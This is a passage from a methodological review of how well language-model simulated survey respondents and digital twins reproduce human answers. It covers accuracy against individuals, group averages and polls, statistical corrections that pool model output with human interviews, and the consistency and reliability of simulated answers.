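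The models also relied on different facts from the ones that matter most for people. People's country best predicted how personally responsible they felt for reducing climate change, followed by how much they cared about nature. Caring about nature accounted for 25% of the facts' predictive power for people's answers, but 54% for Gemini's and 62% for GPT-5-mini's. On whether governments should reduce income differences, valuing equal treatment accounted for 14% for people and 67% for GPT-5-mini. The models rely most on whichever fact sounds most like the question. When the researchers removed the strongest fact for each question, the next strongest took its place in 13 of 15 cases.

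Suchecki and Florès compare this with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's account of how a judge estimates something unseen from imperfect cues. Brunswik separated how informative a cue is from how heavily the judge relies on it. In these terms, the models judge consistently but rely too heavily on some cues.

The prompt may have exaggerated the effect, since the 21 values always came directly before the question. Both models are also fairly small. Instruction tuning is a possible cause. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's output less varied, but their experiment cannot show whether instruction tuning caused the effect.

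### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Suppose nine people share a persona and rate their trust in others from 0 to 10 as 1, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Their average is 5. A model that always gives the persona's typical answer returns 5 nine times, which matches the group average exactly but only three of the nine individual answers. If people with another persona average 6 and the model returns 6 for each of them, it also gets the difference between the groups right.

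More generally, a person's answer is

y = m + e

where m is the average answer for the persona and e is how far this person departs from it. The departures average zero, so a model that always answers m gets every group average right. Its correlation with individuals can still be no higher than the square root of the share of variance that the persona explains. In the European data that is √0.192, or about 0.44.

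Suchecki and Florès found that answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini correlated 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched person. The models' correlations with the estimated average for the persona were 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people. The simulated respondents were therefore closer to the typical answer than real people are, but not very close to the particular person. If a model's answers reflected nothing about a person beyond the persona, their correlation with that person's answers should be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, which is close to the observed values.

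A researcher could restore the missing variety by having the model draw answers at random from the full spread for each persona. The distribution of answers could then be right, but even a perfect model's correlation with individuals would fall from 0.44 to 0.19, because its random variation would be unrelated to the real person's. No simulation built on these facts can match individuals as well as possible and also vary as much as people do. A low correlation with individuals is therefore a weak reason to call a model bad, but a good reason not to treat a simulated respondent as a copy of someone. This matters in depression surveys, for instance, which often aim to find out which of many similar people are unwell.

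Over-determination can produce good averages but doesn't guarantee them, because the model may be wrong about the typical answer. Across the 15 questions, the models' averages differed from the human averages by 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" in politics for 89% of the personas, while 33% of the real people gave that answer. One in five real people said they were not at all interested, but each model gave that answer about once in a thousand times.

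The models also tended to exaggerate differences between personas. A model that perfectly predicted each persona's typical answer would have a persona-explained variance of 0.192, the same as people. Gemini's was 0.617, so its answers varied between personas about 1.8 times as widely as people's (the square root of 0.617 / 0.192). GPT-5-mini's varied about 1.6 times as widely.

### Nineteen studies with digital twins

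Suchecki and Florès gave the models only 31 facts about each person, while each digital twin in Twin-2K-500 had 500 answers, about 128,000 characters of text. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of these participants and their twins, which used GPT-4.1. Several of the studies were new or unpublished, so the model could not have memorized their results. The topics included privacy, luxury goods, news and job choices.

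Across 164 outcomes, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, again with partial credit for near misses, while random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.197 and was positive for 157 outcomes, so the twins' answers carried a little information about their counterparts. They varied less than people's answers on 154 outcomes, and their averages missed the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues liken that to the error from averaging the answers of about ten real people.

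Twins built from only 14 demographic facts were almost as accurate as twins built from all 500 answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The extra information did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's real answers. For one outcome, feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56 while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Correlation is the better test of whether twins capture differences between people, because the accuracy score gives partial credit, which rewards guesses near the middle.

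Even correlations need to be interpreted with care. The interview study by Park and colleagues originally reported higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that it correlated each person's answers with their agent's across questions. An agent can do well on that measure just by agreeing with the statements most people agree with. Peng and colleagues instead correlated across people for each question, which removes that advantage.

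The 19 studies also contain a result in the twins' favour. Researchers would have to run the actual study on about 180 people before XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, could match the twins' correlations. So a twin's rough guess can be of some use when no data exist yet.

### Combinations of answers

Survey users often care about how one person's answers fit together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates the number of separate patterns in a set of answers. The ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix (the amounts of variation along each independent pattern). With 15 questions, it would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Each question went to the model in a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not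 affect later ones. The models' answers still moved together more than people's did, probably because they depended on the same few facts. Random error in people's answers may explain part of the gap, since it weakens the correlations between questions.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) examines the combination of answers each respondent gives. If half the people in a survey were religious and opposed to legal abortion, and the other half were neither, a simulation that flipped a coin for each answer would match the survey's 50% on both questions. But about half of its respondents would be either religious and not opposed to legal abortion or nonreligious and opposed to it, and no one in the population has either combination of views.

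Kumagae and Kaneko treat each respondent as a list of 100 answers. For every real person, they find the simulated respondent with the most similar list and measure the distance between the two lists. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people the simulation represents worst, and divide it by the same figure calculated among real people. They call this ratio the respondent coverage gap. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would, and a larger gap means worse coverage.

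They tested six language models on two American surveys. For comparison, they used two simple statistical methods that need human data. The first uses the human percentages to draw each answer independently, like the coin flips above. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers is correlated.

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
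| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, corrected to match human percentages | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Independent draws from human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, a method that ignores how a person's answers relate to each other. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the same people they used for the test, which favours those methods, and they present them as reference points rather than competitors. Once the researchers corrected the models' percentages, the models beat independent draws, so their combinations of answers contain some real information, but they still fell well short of the copula, another statistical method.

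The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated respondents clustered around common types of people, leaving out unusual ones. On the election survey, Qwen3.5 9B produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real participant. Common measures do not detect these problems. On one overall measure of correlation, independent draws scored about as well as one half of the human sample did when compared with the other half.

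### Tests against real polls

Pew built digital twins and tested them against its own surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Both errors would be expected from a model that gives everyone the typical answer for their persona.

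The polling company Verasight has run a longer series of tests, though it sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the failure of simulated ones. Morris and Leff recount that its first test gave good overall results, but errors within subgroups averaged about 10 points and reached 30. For a later study, the company tried to build the best simulation it could. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports errors of 2.1 and 1.8 points on familiar questions, but up to 12.8 points on new ones. As Hou and Wang would expect, increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a poll of people, ten times as many respondents would cut the random sampling error by about two thirds.

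If the argument from principle is right, we should expect the gap between familiar and new questions. Americans have answered questions about well-known political figures for years, and the results appear throughout the training text. On a new issue, the model has to estimate answers from people's party and general outlook. Verasight itself describes simulated samples as "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

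Models did even worse at simulating product surveys. In *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Morris and Leff compared simulated consumers with a national survey about coffee and found an average error of 19.8 points. The model greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee and how many buy particular brands, and it favoured famous brands. These results are much worse than those for personal care products in the previous section, but that study ranked new products by average appeal, while this one estimated the share of people who behave in a certain way.

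Elections allow a test that does not depend on another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls of 14 Senate races with polling averages from the same day. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the polling averages by 6.4, measured as root mean square error. This measure gives large misses more weight, so with only 14 races, one or two bad misses could account for much of the difference. The polling averages were not especially accurate either. For predicting elections, this result suggests that simulated polls are worse than real ones, though not useless.

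### Which groups the models get wrong

The direction of the errors within groups varies between tests. Pew found exaggerated differences, while Verasight found that its simulation pulled groups towards an even split. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), which compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on topics including health, crime, work and politics, helps explain how both can happen. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. Suchecki and Florès similarly found that differences between personas were exaggerated on obedience and muted on interest in politics. Researchers therefore cannot correct these errors by shrinking every difference by a set amount.

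Overall, using the survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues likewise found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

Some of this probably comes from models relying on the most obvious cue. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that, on every issue they examined, models inferred people's political opinions largely from their party. This works for typical party members, but the models did much worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans. These are often the people pollsters struggle to reach, and for whom simulated respondents might otherwise be most useful.

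### Richer personas, fine-tuning and newer models

Defenders say that many of these tests used personas with little detail. There is good evidence that more information helps, as the interview agents in the previous section showed, but it helps most when it is relevant to the question. The twins in the 19 studies had far more text than a demographic persona but were hardly more accurate on new topics. In Verasight's coffee survey, adding information about related behaviour reduced some errors, but not enough to make the results reliable.

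Companies that sell digital twins report better results. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* claims that twins using data on people's observed behaviour have an average error of 3.3 points on surveys about topics such as shopping, media and health. The company also reports that 48% of its more than 40 benchmark surveys had errors under 5 points. These figures come from a vendor testing its own product, and Verasight's come from a competitor.

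Another reply is that developers should train models on real survey answers. Verasight tried this, along with other improvements to its best model, in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, and later described the results of its first three studies as largely discouraging. Peng and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on data about human behaviour, and found its performance unsatisfactory. They caution that the cause may be the older Llama model it was built on or their own formatting. The specialised European system in the previous section did better than simple statistical baselines on survey series it had trained on, so fine-tuning can work when the questions are similar, but the evidence for new questions is weaker.

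The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) found too little variety in ChatGPT 3.5's answers, and the problem persists in much later models. Verasight found that newer models did not help, and Suchecki and Florès cite a Pew finding that more reasoning effort made little difference to how often simulated answers matched real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko got some improvement from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With some settings, individual models did as well as independent draws or slightly better, but none did as well as the copula. However, Park and colleagues measured clear gains between generations of models, and Claude Opus 5.5 had low errors on European questions. Most of the critical studies used models weaker than the best available in late 2026, so their exact error rates are probably out of date.

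A better model can learn what is typical of each kind of person, which would correct wrong averages, exaggerated group differences and implausible combinations of answers. It cannot supply facts about an individual that the persona leaves out. Given the 31 facts about each European, even a perfect model's answers would correlate only about 0.44 with those of the individuals. Predicting individuals more accurately would require richer personas, and the extra information usually has to come from asking the people themselves.

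## The case for limited use alongside human data

Researchers who take the middle position think simulated answers can be useful if their errors are known. They either correct the answers with human data or use the model only where a rough answer will do. Both approaches can work with an inaccurate model, but the amount of interviewing they save depends heavily on how inaccurate it is.

### Correcting the average

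Suppose a polling company simulates answers for 10,000 people on its list, and 60% agree with some statement. It also interviews 200 of them, chosen at random. Of those 200, 48% agree, while the simulated answers for the same 200 put the figure at 57%. The model is nine points too high where the company can check it, so the company takes nine points off the total:

corrected estimate = simulated mean + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

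= 60% + (48% − 57%) = 51%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the second term cancels any bias in the first.

The same sum can be written as 48% + (60% − 57%). The interviews give the estimate of 48%, and the model adds three points. Judging by the simulated answers, the 200 interviewees happen to be slightly less inclined to agree than the full list, and the three points correct for that. The adjustment is only as good as the model's ability to predict which people will agree, and simulated respondents are weakest at this.

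A researcher can allow for this by multiplying the three points by a weight. With the best weight and unlimited simulated answers,

Var(corrected estimate) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(human mean alone)

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their simulated counterparts'. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its square is 0.078, so 200 interviews count as 200 / 0.922, or about 217. On an evenly split question the margin of error falls from 6.9 points to 6.7.

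The weight matters a good deal. Gemini's answers had 0.872 times the variance of people's, so adding the full three points gives a variance of 1 + 0.872 − 2 × 0.28 × √0.872, or 1.35 times that of the interviews alone. The estimate from 200 interviews would then be only as precise as one from 148 interviews without the model, and the company would have done better to ignore the model. The best weight here is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 48.9% instead of 51%.

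Better models can raise the gain only so far, because the 31 facts in those personas allow a correlation of at most 0.44. At that correlation, 200 interviews count as about 248. For them to count as about 400, the correlation would have to be 0.71.

A correction that improves estimates for the whole population can also make them less accurate for some groups. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a correction that reduced bias by 44.7% for non-Hispanic White respondents but increased it by 58.5% for women. Correcting each group separately avoids this but requires interviews with each group.

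### Total survey error in a simulation

A researcher who knows only that a simulation is off by nine points cannot tell what to fix. To find the source of error, survey methodologists use the total survey error framework, which separates whom a survey reaches (representation) from what is learned from them (measurement). Suchecki and Florès report that Sen and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to simulation by tracing error to the design stage that caused it. When Sen and colleagues applied it to votes in the 2024 American National Election Studies, the design choice that improved results most consistently was including attitudes such as party and ideology in the persona.

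In a simulation, representation errors come from the mix of personas, while measurement errors come from the model's answers for each persona and from the step that converts its text into a point on a scale. Tigre and Souto make nearly the same distinction for consumer research, between the wrong "who" and the wrong "what".

A simulated panel can have the wrong mix of people, and the model can give the wrong answers for them. These errors need different remedies. Suppose 40% of a company's customers are young, and 50% of the young customers and 30% of the older ones would buy a product, so real demand is 38%. A simulated panel is 60% young, and the model has 70% of the young personas and 30% of the older ones buying, which gives an estimate of 54%. Reweighting the panel to the right mix of ages lowers the estimate to 46%. The remaining eight-point error comes from the model's answers for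 young people, and only answers from real young customers can reveal it.

The model's output gives little indication that important information is missing. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three facts that GPT-5-mini relied on most, its answers became more uniform, with the most common answer's share rising from 45% to 55% on average.

Human surveys also have representation errors, since many people don't respond. Tigre and Souto tested a correction that uses the simulated answers and also weights respondents by how likely people like them were to reply. In simulations where recorded characteristics explained who replied, its bias stayed below 0.03 as long as either the model of who replies or the model of what they answer was right. Even then, in some cases its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. When replying depended on the answer itself,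 the bias was about 0.23 and almost none of the intervals contained the true value. A survey about mood would have this problem if people with depression were less likely to fill it in.

Tigre and Souto propose that researchers trust a simulated panel, correct it or abandon it. Trusting it requires human answers to the target question that the researcher held back for testing. Their correction also requires a record of who replied, good reason to think that known characteristics explain the refusals, and a list of everyone the survey invited, which many public datasets lack.

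### How many people a model is worth

Simulated answers cost almost nothing, but generating thousands of them can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) illustrate this in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement but the model's figure settles at 60%. A few simulated answers give a wide confidence interval that includes 40%, but by about the eighteenth answer in their illustration, the interval has narrowed around 60% and no longer includes the true value.

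Their method works out how many simulated answers are safe to use. It starts from questions that people have already answered. For each question, it builds an interval from k simulated answers, in the simplest version

mean ± 1.96 × s × √(C / k)

where s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and C is a fixed number above 1 that widens the interval. The researcher raises k until the intervals miss the human result on more than 2.5% of the questions. (For a 95% interval the limit would be 5%, but they halve it because the human results are themselves estimates.) The largest k that passes, divided by C, is the model's effective number of respondents. It is as if the model were a call centre with that many real people inside, one of whom picks up each time.

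GPT-4o had the highest effective number of eight models, about 58, on 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to simulate how many pupils would answer correctly, no model exceeded about 20.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use a simpler definition. A model is worth r people if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a random sample of r people:

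r = V / G

V is the variance of one person's answer and G is the model's squared error, each summed over the answer options and averaged over many questions. If people split 60–40 on a question with two options, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the model predicts 70–30, G is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and r is 0.48 / 0.02 = 24. A model that typically misses by ten points on such questions is about as accurate as a survey of 24 people.

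With this definition, the two sources can easily be combined by counting the model's prediction as r extra respondents. Suppose 48% of 100 interviewees agree, and a model worth 23 people predicts 60%. The pooled estimate is (100 × 48% + 23 × 60%) / 123, or 50.2%, and on average it is as accurate as 123 interviews. The paired correction described earlier adds a percentage to the sample, while pooling adds a fixed number of people, so pooling helps a survey of 20 a great deal and a survey of 1,000 hardly at all. Pooling also leaves some of the model's bias in the result. In this example, a model that is 30 points off on a question would shift the estimate by 5.6 points.

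Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 961 questions from seven long-running survey programmes. The models' answers were worth those of 6 to 23 people, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. Using another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10 people, more than any of the five small open-weight models. Recall of published results probably inflates some scores, since Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on questions from the General Social Survey and 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. On 250 questions that pollsters asked after the models' training ended, the models' answers were worth those of 7 to 49 people. Those polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

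These numbers are not comparable with the 58 for GPT-4o, a much weaker model. Huang and colleagues estimated one average score per question, so errors on different options could cancel, whereas Bang and colleagues counted the error on every option.

Combining several models does not help much. If the sixteen models made unrelated errors, together they would be as informative as 207 human respondents, but the best combination was only as informative as 25.

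### Adding answers from the same survey

Giving a model real answers to other questions is much more worthwhile. Bang and colleagues took 246 questions from a weekly American poll, showed each model the real results for some of them, and asked it to predict the rest.

| What Claude Fable 5.2 had to work with | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 31 |
| Combined with twelve other models | 33 |
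| Real results for 3 other questions in the survey | 39 |
| Real results for 10 other questions | 45 |
| Real results for half the survey | 51 |

A model's errors on related questions tend to go in the same direction, so a real poll on one question can help correct the model's estimate on another. Suppose a model puts a senator's approval at 60% and a governor's at 55%, and a real poll finds 47% for the governor. If the model overstates both by the same amount, the senator's figure should be about 47% + (60% − 55%) = 52%. When the two errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, this adjustment divides the model's mean squared error by 1 / (2(1 − ρ)), which is 2.5 at a correlation of 0.8. Averaging two models whose errors have the same correlation divides it by 2 / (1 + ρ), which is only 1.11.

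The gain was largest when the model saw the result of another question from the same set of similar questions, such as approval ratings of several politicians. Seeing a human result also improved predictions for subgroups. Fable 5.2's predictions alone were as informative as surveying 27 members of a group, and using the overall result as the prediction for every group was as informative as surveying 15. When the model received the overall result and predicted how each group would differ from it, the predictions were as informative as surveying 163.

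Part of this gain may come from predicting the particular poll rather than public opinion. Results from other pollsters in the same week raised Fable 5.2 only from 30 to 31, while half of the same survey raised it to 54 on the same questions. Questions in one survey share a sample and a pollster's habits, and Bang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the effects of these from real opinion.

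Language models also do not replace interviews on the questions that matter. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with Fable 5.2's predictions was as accurate as interviewing 81 people per question. Asking 100 people half of the questions each, and using the model to predict their other answers, was equivalent to interviewing 72. If the same question was asked a few weeks earlier, the old result is better than any model and is equivalent to interviewing 286 people.

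All of this concerns the percentages on single questions, and correcting those does not correct the links between one person's answers. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found that a model they had trained on one question at a time could match each question's percentages and still get these links badly wrong. They measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of a total score from how strongly the answers vary together. On questions about personal values that the model had not seen in training, its alpha was off by 0.41 on average. Adding a second model, trained on the complete questionnaires of the same 1,000 real people, cut the error to 0.07.

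### The Baltimore pretest

Choosing survey questions suits an imperfect model because the real survey will then reveal its mistakes. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* tests this on the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. The researchers built one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, using that person's profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. The researchers registered the predictions, tests and pass marks on 8 July 2026, before that survey began, so the answers of its 1,161 respondents could not have influenced the model or the analysis.

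The researchers looked at rankings because a survey designer mostly wants to know which questions to keep. A question that separates groups may be worth keeping, but one that nearly everyone answers the same way is a poor use of space. They ranked the questions by average answer, by variance and by the gap between two groups, then calculated the rank correlation between the model's rankings and the human ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also compared random halves of the human sample to see how high the correlation could reasonably go.

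| Questions ranked by | Model and people | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Four of the six predictions passed, but those for variance and ideology failed. The variance failure is more worrying because the human ranking was almost free of noise. The model's answers varied too little (0.06 on average, against 0.10 for people), so it was poor at spotting questions with little variation, and finding those questions is one of the main reasons to pretest. Training the model on an earlier round raised the correlation to 0.44, still less than half the maximum the human sample allowed. On ideology,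 there was less difference to detect, since conservatives and liberals in Baltimore hardly disagreed about shops, windows and bus trips.

The ranking of means was far better than those from two simple statistical forecasts based on the 2025 data (0.22 and 0.19). The estimate is still imprecise because it covers only 22 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

The answers were poor estimates of public opinion. The simulated distribution differed detectably from the human one on 20 of the 22 questions. In the simulation, 85% of residents walked somewhere a few times a week, but only 16% did in the survey. The model also overstated what residents knew. In the simulation, 4% knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of survey respondents. The model predicted the direction of group differences better than their size.

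The study does not show that designers who use these rankings choose better questions. A pilot with a few dozen people might work as well, and it would also reveal questions that people misunderstand.

### Checks and professional guidance

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that accuracy about individuals should not be the central test of a simulation when the aim is to describe a population. That is reasonable for ranking questions or pooling percentages, but not for the paired correction, whose gain comes entirely from predicting individuals.

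*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two inexpensive checks that a team can run before paying for a large human sample. The first tests whether the model's answers are arithmetically consistent. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness 2 out of 6 and simulated women rate it 4, the model's "average person" cannot rate it 5. The second compares the model's answers with what experts already expect, such as a gap between men and women on claims about abortion and no gap on whether a circle is round. Neumann and colleagues tested nine models on claims that fact-checkers might review, and none passed both checks. Passing would not prove a simulation accurate, but failing is a reason to stop.

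Esomar, an association for market researchers, published guidance in 2025 for companies buying synthetic data. Writing for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild and colleagues ask researchers to disclose which tasks they gave to AI, how many human respondents they had, and how people validated and supervised the work. The number of human respondents is the most useful of these disclosures, because a simulated sample of 5,000 may carry no more information than a few dozen interviews.

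### Carrying a calibration over to new questions

Pooling requires an estimate of how much weight the model's answers deserve, and that estimate comes from old questions. Critics object that a model's performance on old questions may be a poor guide to its performance on a new one. Huang, Wu and Wang's proof of their guarantee assumes that the new question is drawn at random from the same pool as the calibration questions, and a question about last week's news does not meet that assumption. Tigre and Souto cite Verasight simulations that were off by 9.8 to 18.2 points on new questions about immigration. Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that good performance will carry over to another use or to the future.

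Defenders of limited use can cite tests of it. Bang and colleagues estimated weights on six survey programmes and applied them to the seventh, where 20 interviews became worth 43 and 100 became worth 123, almost exactly as their theory predicts. They then ran the same procedure, unchanged, on two later polls. Seeing half the survey still made the model worth 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as it was alone, though the range was 1.0 to 1.7 times on the 53 questions that had not appeared before. In Baltimore, the model ranked the means of the 12 questions with new wording or answer scales slightly better, at 0.80, than those of the full set.

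Misjudging a model's worth also does limited harm. Pooling its answers with human interviews is better than using the interviews alone as long as the researcher gives the model less than twice its proper weight. At three times the proper weight, the average squared error is at most 12.5% higher than with interviews alone. Treating a model as worth 23 respondents when it is worth 8 therefore does little damage across a whole survey.

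A model can be badly wrong on a single question. In Bang and colleagues' tests, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Comparing models does not identify those questions, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. The paired correction avoids this problem by measuring the error on the question itself, but at present correlations between model and human answers, it makes 200 interviews only about as precise as 217.

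## Whether a simulated respondent gives the same answer twice

Pooling interviews with simulated answers works only while the simulated answers remain stable. A weight estimated for a model's answers in March is no longer useful if the same personas answer differently in June. Researchers can check stability by sending the same prompt again, rewording the question, asking several questions about the same topic, or rerunning the whole study on a newer model. People are not fully consistent on any of these checks, so a simulation can be too consistent as well as too erratic.

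### Sending the same prompt again

Participants in Park and colleagues' interview study matched their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks, and only about half of Zaller and Feldman's respondents answered a political question the same way six months later. In *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) treat any recorded answer as one draw from the range of answers a person might give. To measure that range, they had 193 people distribute balls over the answer options for 100 questions according to how likely they were to choose each one.

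Most language models repeat their answers at least as consistently as people do. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models six facts about each of 340 participants in the 2022 General Social Survey and asked two questions about vaccines, ten times each, at a low temperature of 0.2. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the repeats always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

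The high scores don't mean the answers are accurate. On every run, about 34% of the respondents simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed that vaccines are safe, compared with 4% of the real people.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran a larger test at a more usual temperature of 0.7. They gave each of 31 models the same 30 personas 20 times and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scale scores that comes from differences between personas rather than between repeats. The median was 0.87, but the values ranged widely, from 0.52 to 0.93. For 23 models, the correlation was at least 0.78, a published figure for people.

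Someone who wants a stand-in for people should find the steadiness odd. The personas in that test contained eleven facts, such as age, job and the size of the employer, and those facts barely predict how a person answers. A regression on them improved forecasts of individuals' answers by 1.0%. A model that knows only these facts ought therefore to be nearly as unsure about one person as about a stranger. In a follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found that the 20 repeats were as concentrated as a choice among about 1.4 equally likely options, while real answers across the sample were as spread out as a choice among about 3.9. (These figures convert their entropies of 0.32 and 1.36 into numbers of options.)

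Raising the temperature makes individual answers vary more but barely changes the averages. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, the average of an index on a 1–4 scale differed by at most about 0.02 points between temperature settings, while individual answers changed considerably more. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) attributes the remaining variation to small rounding differences and unannounced provider updates. It also warns that some providers cache requests, so a repeated request may return the stored answer and make the model look more consistent than it is.

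Averages of several answers are more consistent than single answers, as they are with people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports on 50 models that answered questionnaires under neutral instructions, without simulating anyone. For three questions that appeared twice, the two answers matched 70.5% of the time and correlated at 0.55. For 35 questions that appeared in two different questionnaires, the models' average answers in one correlated at 0.915 with their averages in the other.

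Perfect repetition can also be worthless. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's follow-up includes "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale and generate no text. Several gave exactly the same probabilities when given the same request twice. Without a persona, these models gave the same 68 answers for all 100 respondents. Both variances in the earlier formula for reliability, Var(T) / Var(X), are then zero, so the ratio is undefined.

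### Rewording the question

A person's answer should stay about the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and should change when the meaning does. Models can fail in both ways. Jamie Cummins, in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, cites an experiment by Schröder and colleagues (2025) in which small edits changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People adjusted their judgements, but the models gave almost the same ratings as before. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite a finding by Tjuatja and colleagues that models react to changes in wording that do not affect people's answers.

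A harder test is to ask the same questions in another language. *Plausible but Not Valid* had models answer a questionnaire in both Lithuanian and English while simulating the same 30 people. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.89, but the average answer to a question moved by 0.26 points, about five times the 0.05 points between two runs in one language. Nobody gave both versions to the same Lithuanians, so we don't know how much of this difference is normal for human respondents.

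Questionnaires often include reversed statements, which run opposite to the rest of the scale, such as "I usually resist new ideas" in a scale of openness to change. Someone who welcomes change should agree with most of that scale but reject this statement. On the two scales with reversed statements, people rated the ordinary statements an average of 2.00 points higher than the reversed ones. The median gap among 47 text-generating models was 1.20 points. One decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86 out of 5, while people gave it 1.86. The model apparently treated most reversed statements as if they were ordinary ones.

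### Cronbach's alpha and how it can mislead

Researchers rarely ask people the same questionnaire twice. They usually estimate reliability from one sitting with Cronbach's alpha, the measure that Huang, Li and Shao used (it is unrelated to Krippendorff's). For J questions it is

α = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances of the individual answers, and alpha is 0. The more the answers move together, the larger the variance of the total and the closer alpha is to 1. Psychologists often want an alpha of at least 0.7 or 0.8.

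Now suppose four simulated respondents fill in a nine-question scale with answers from 0 to 3. One answers 0 to everything, one answers 1 to everything, one 2 and one 3. Each question has a variance of 1.25, so the nine variances sum to 11.25. The totals are 0, 9, 18 and 27, with a variance of 101.25. Then

α = 9/8 × (1 − 11.25 / 101.25) = 9/8 × 8/9 = 1

If each respondent gives the same answer to all nine questions, the formula gives 1 however many respondents choose each answer, provided they don't all choose the same one. Every question then has the same variance v, so the questions' variances sum to 9v and the total has variance 81v.

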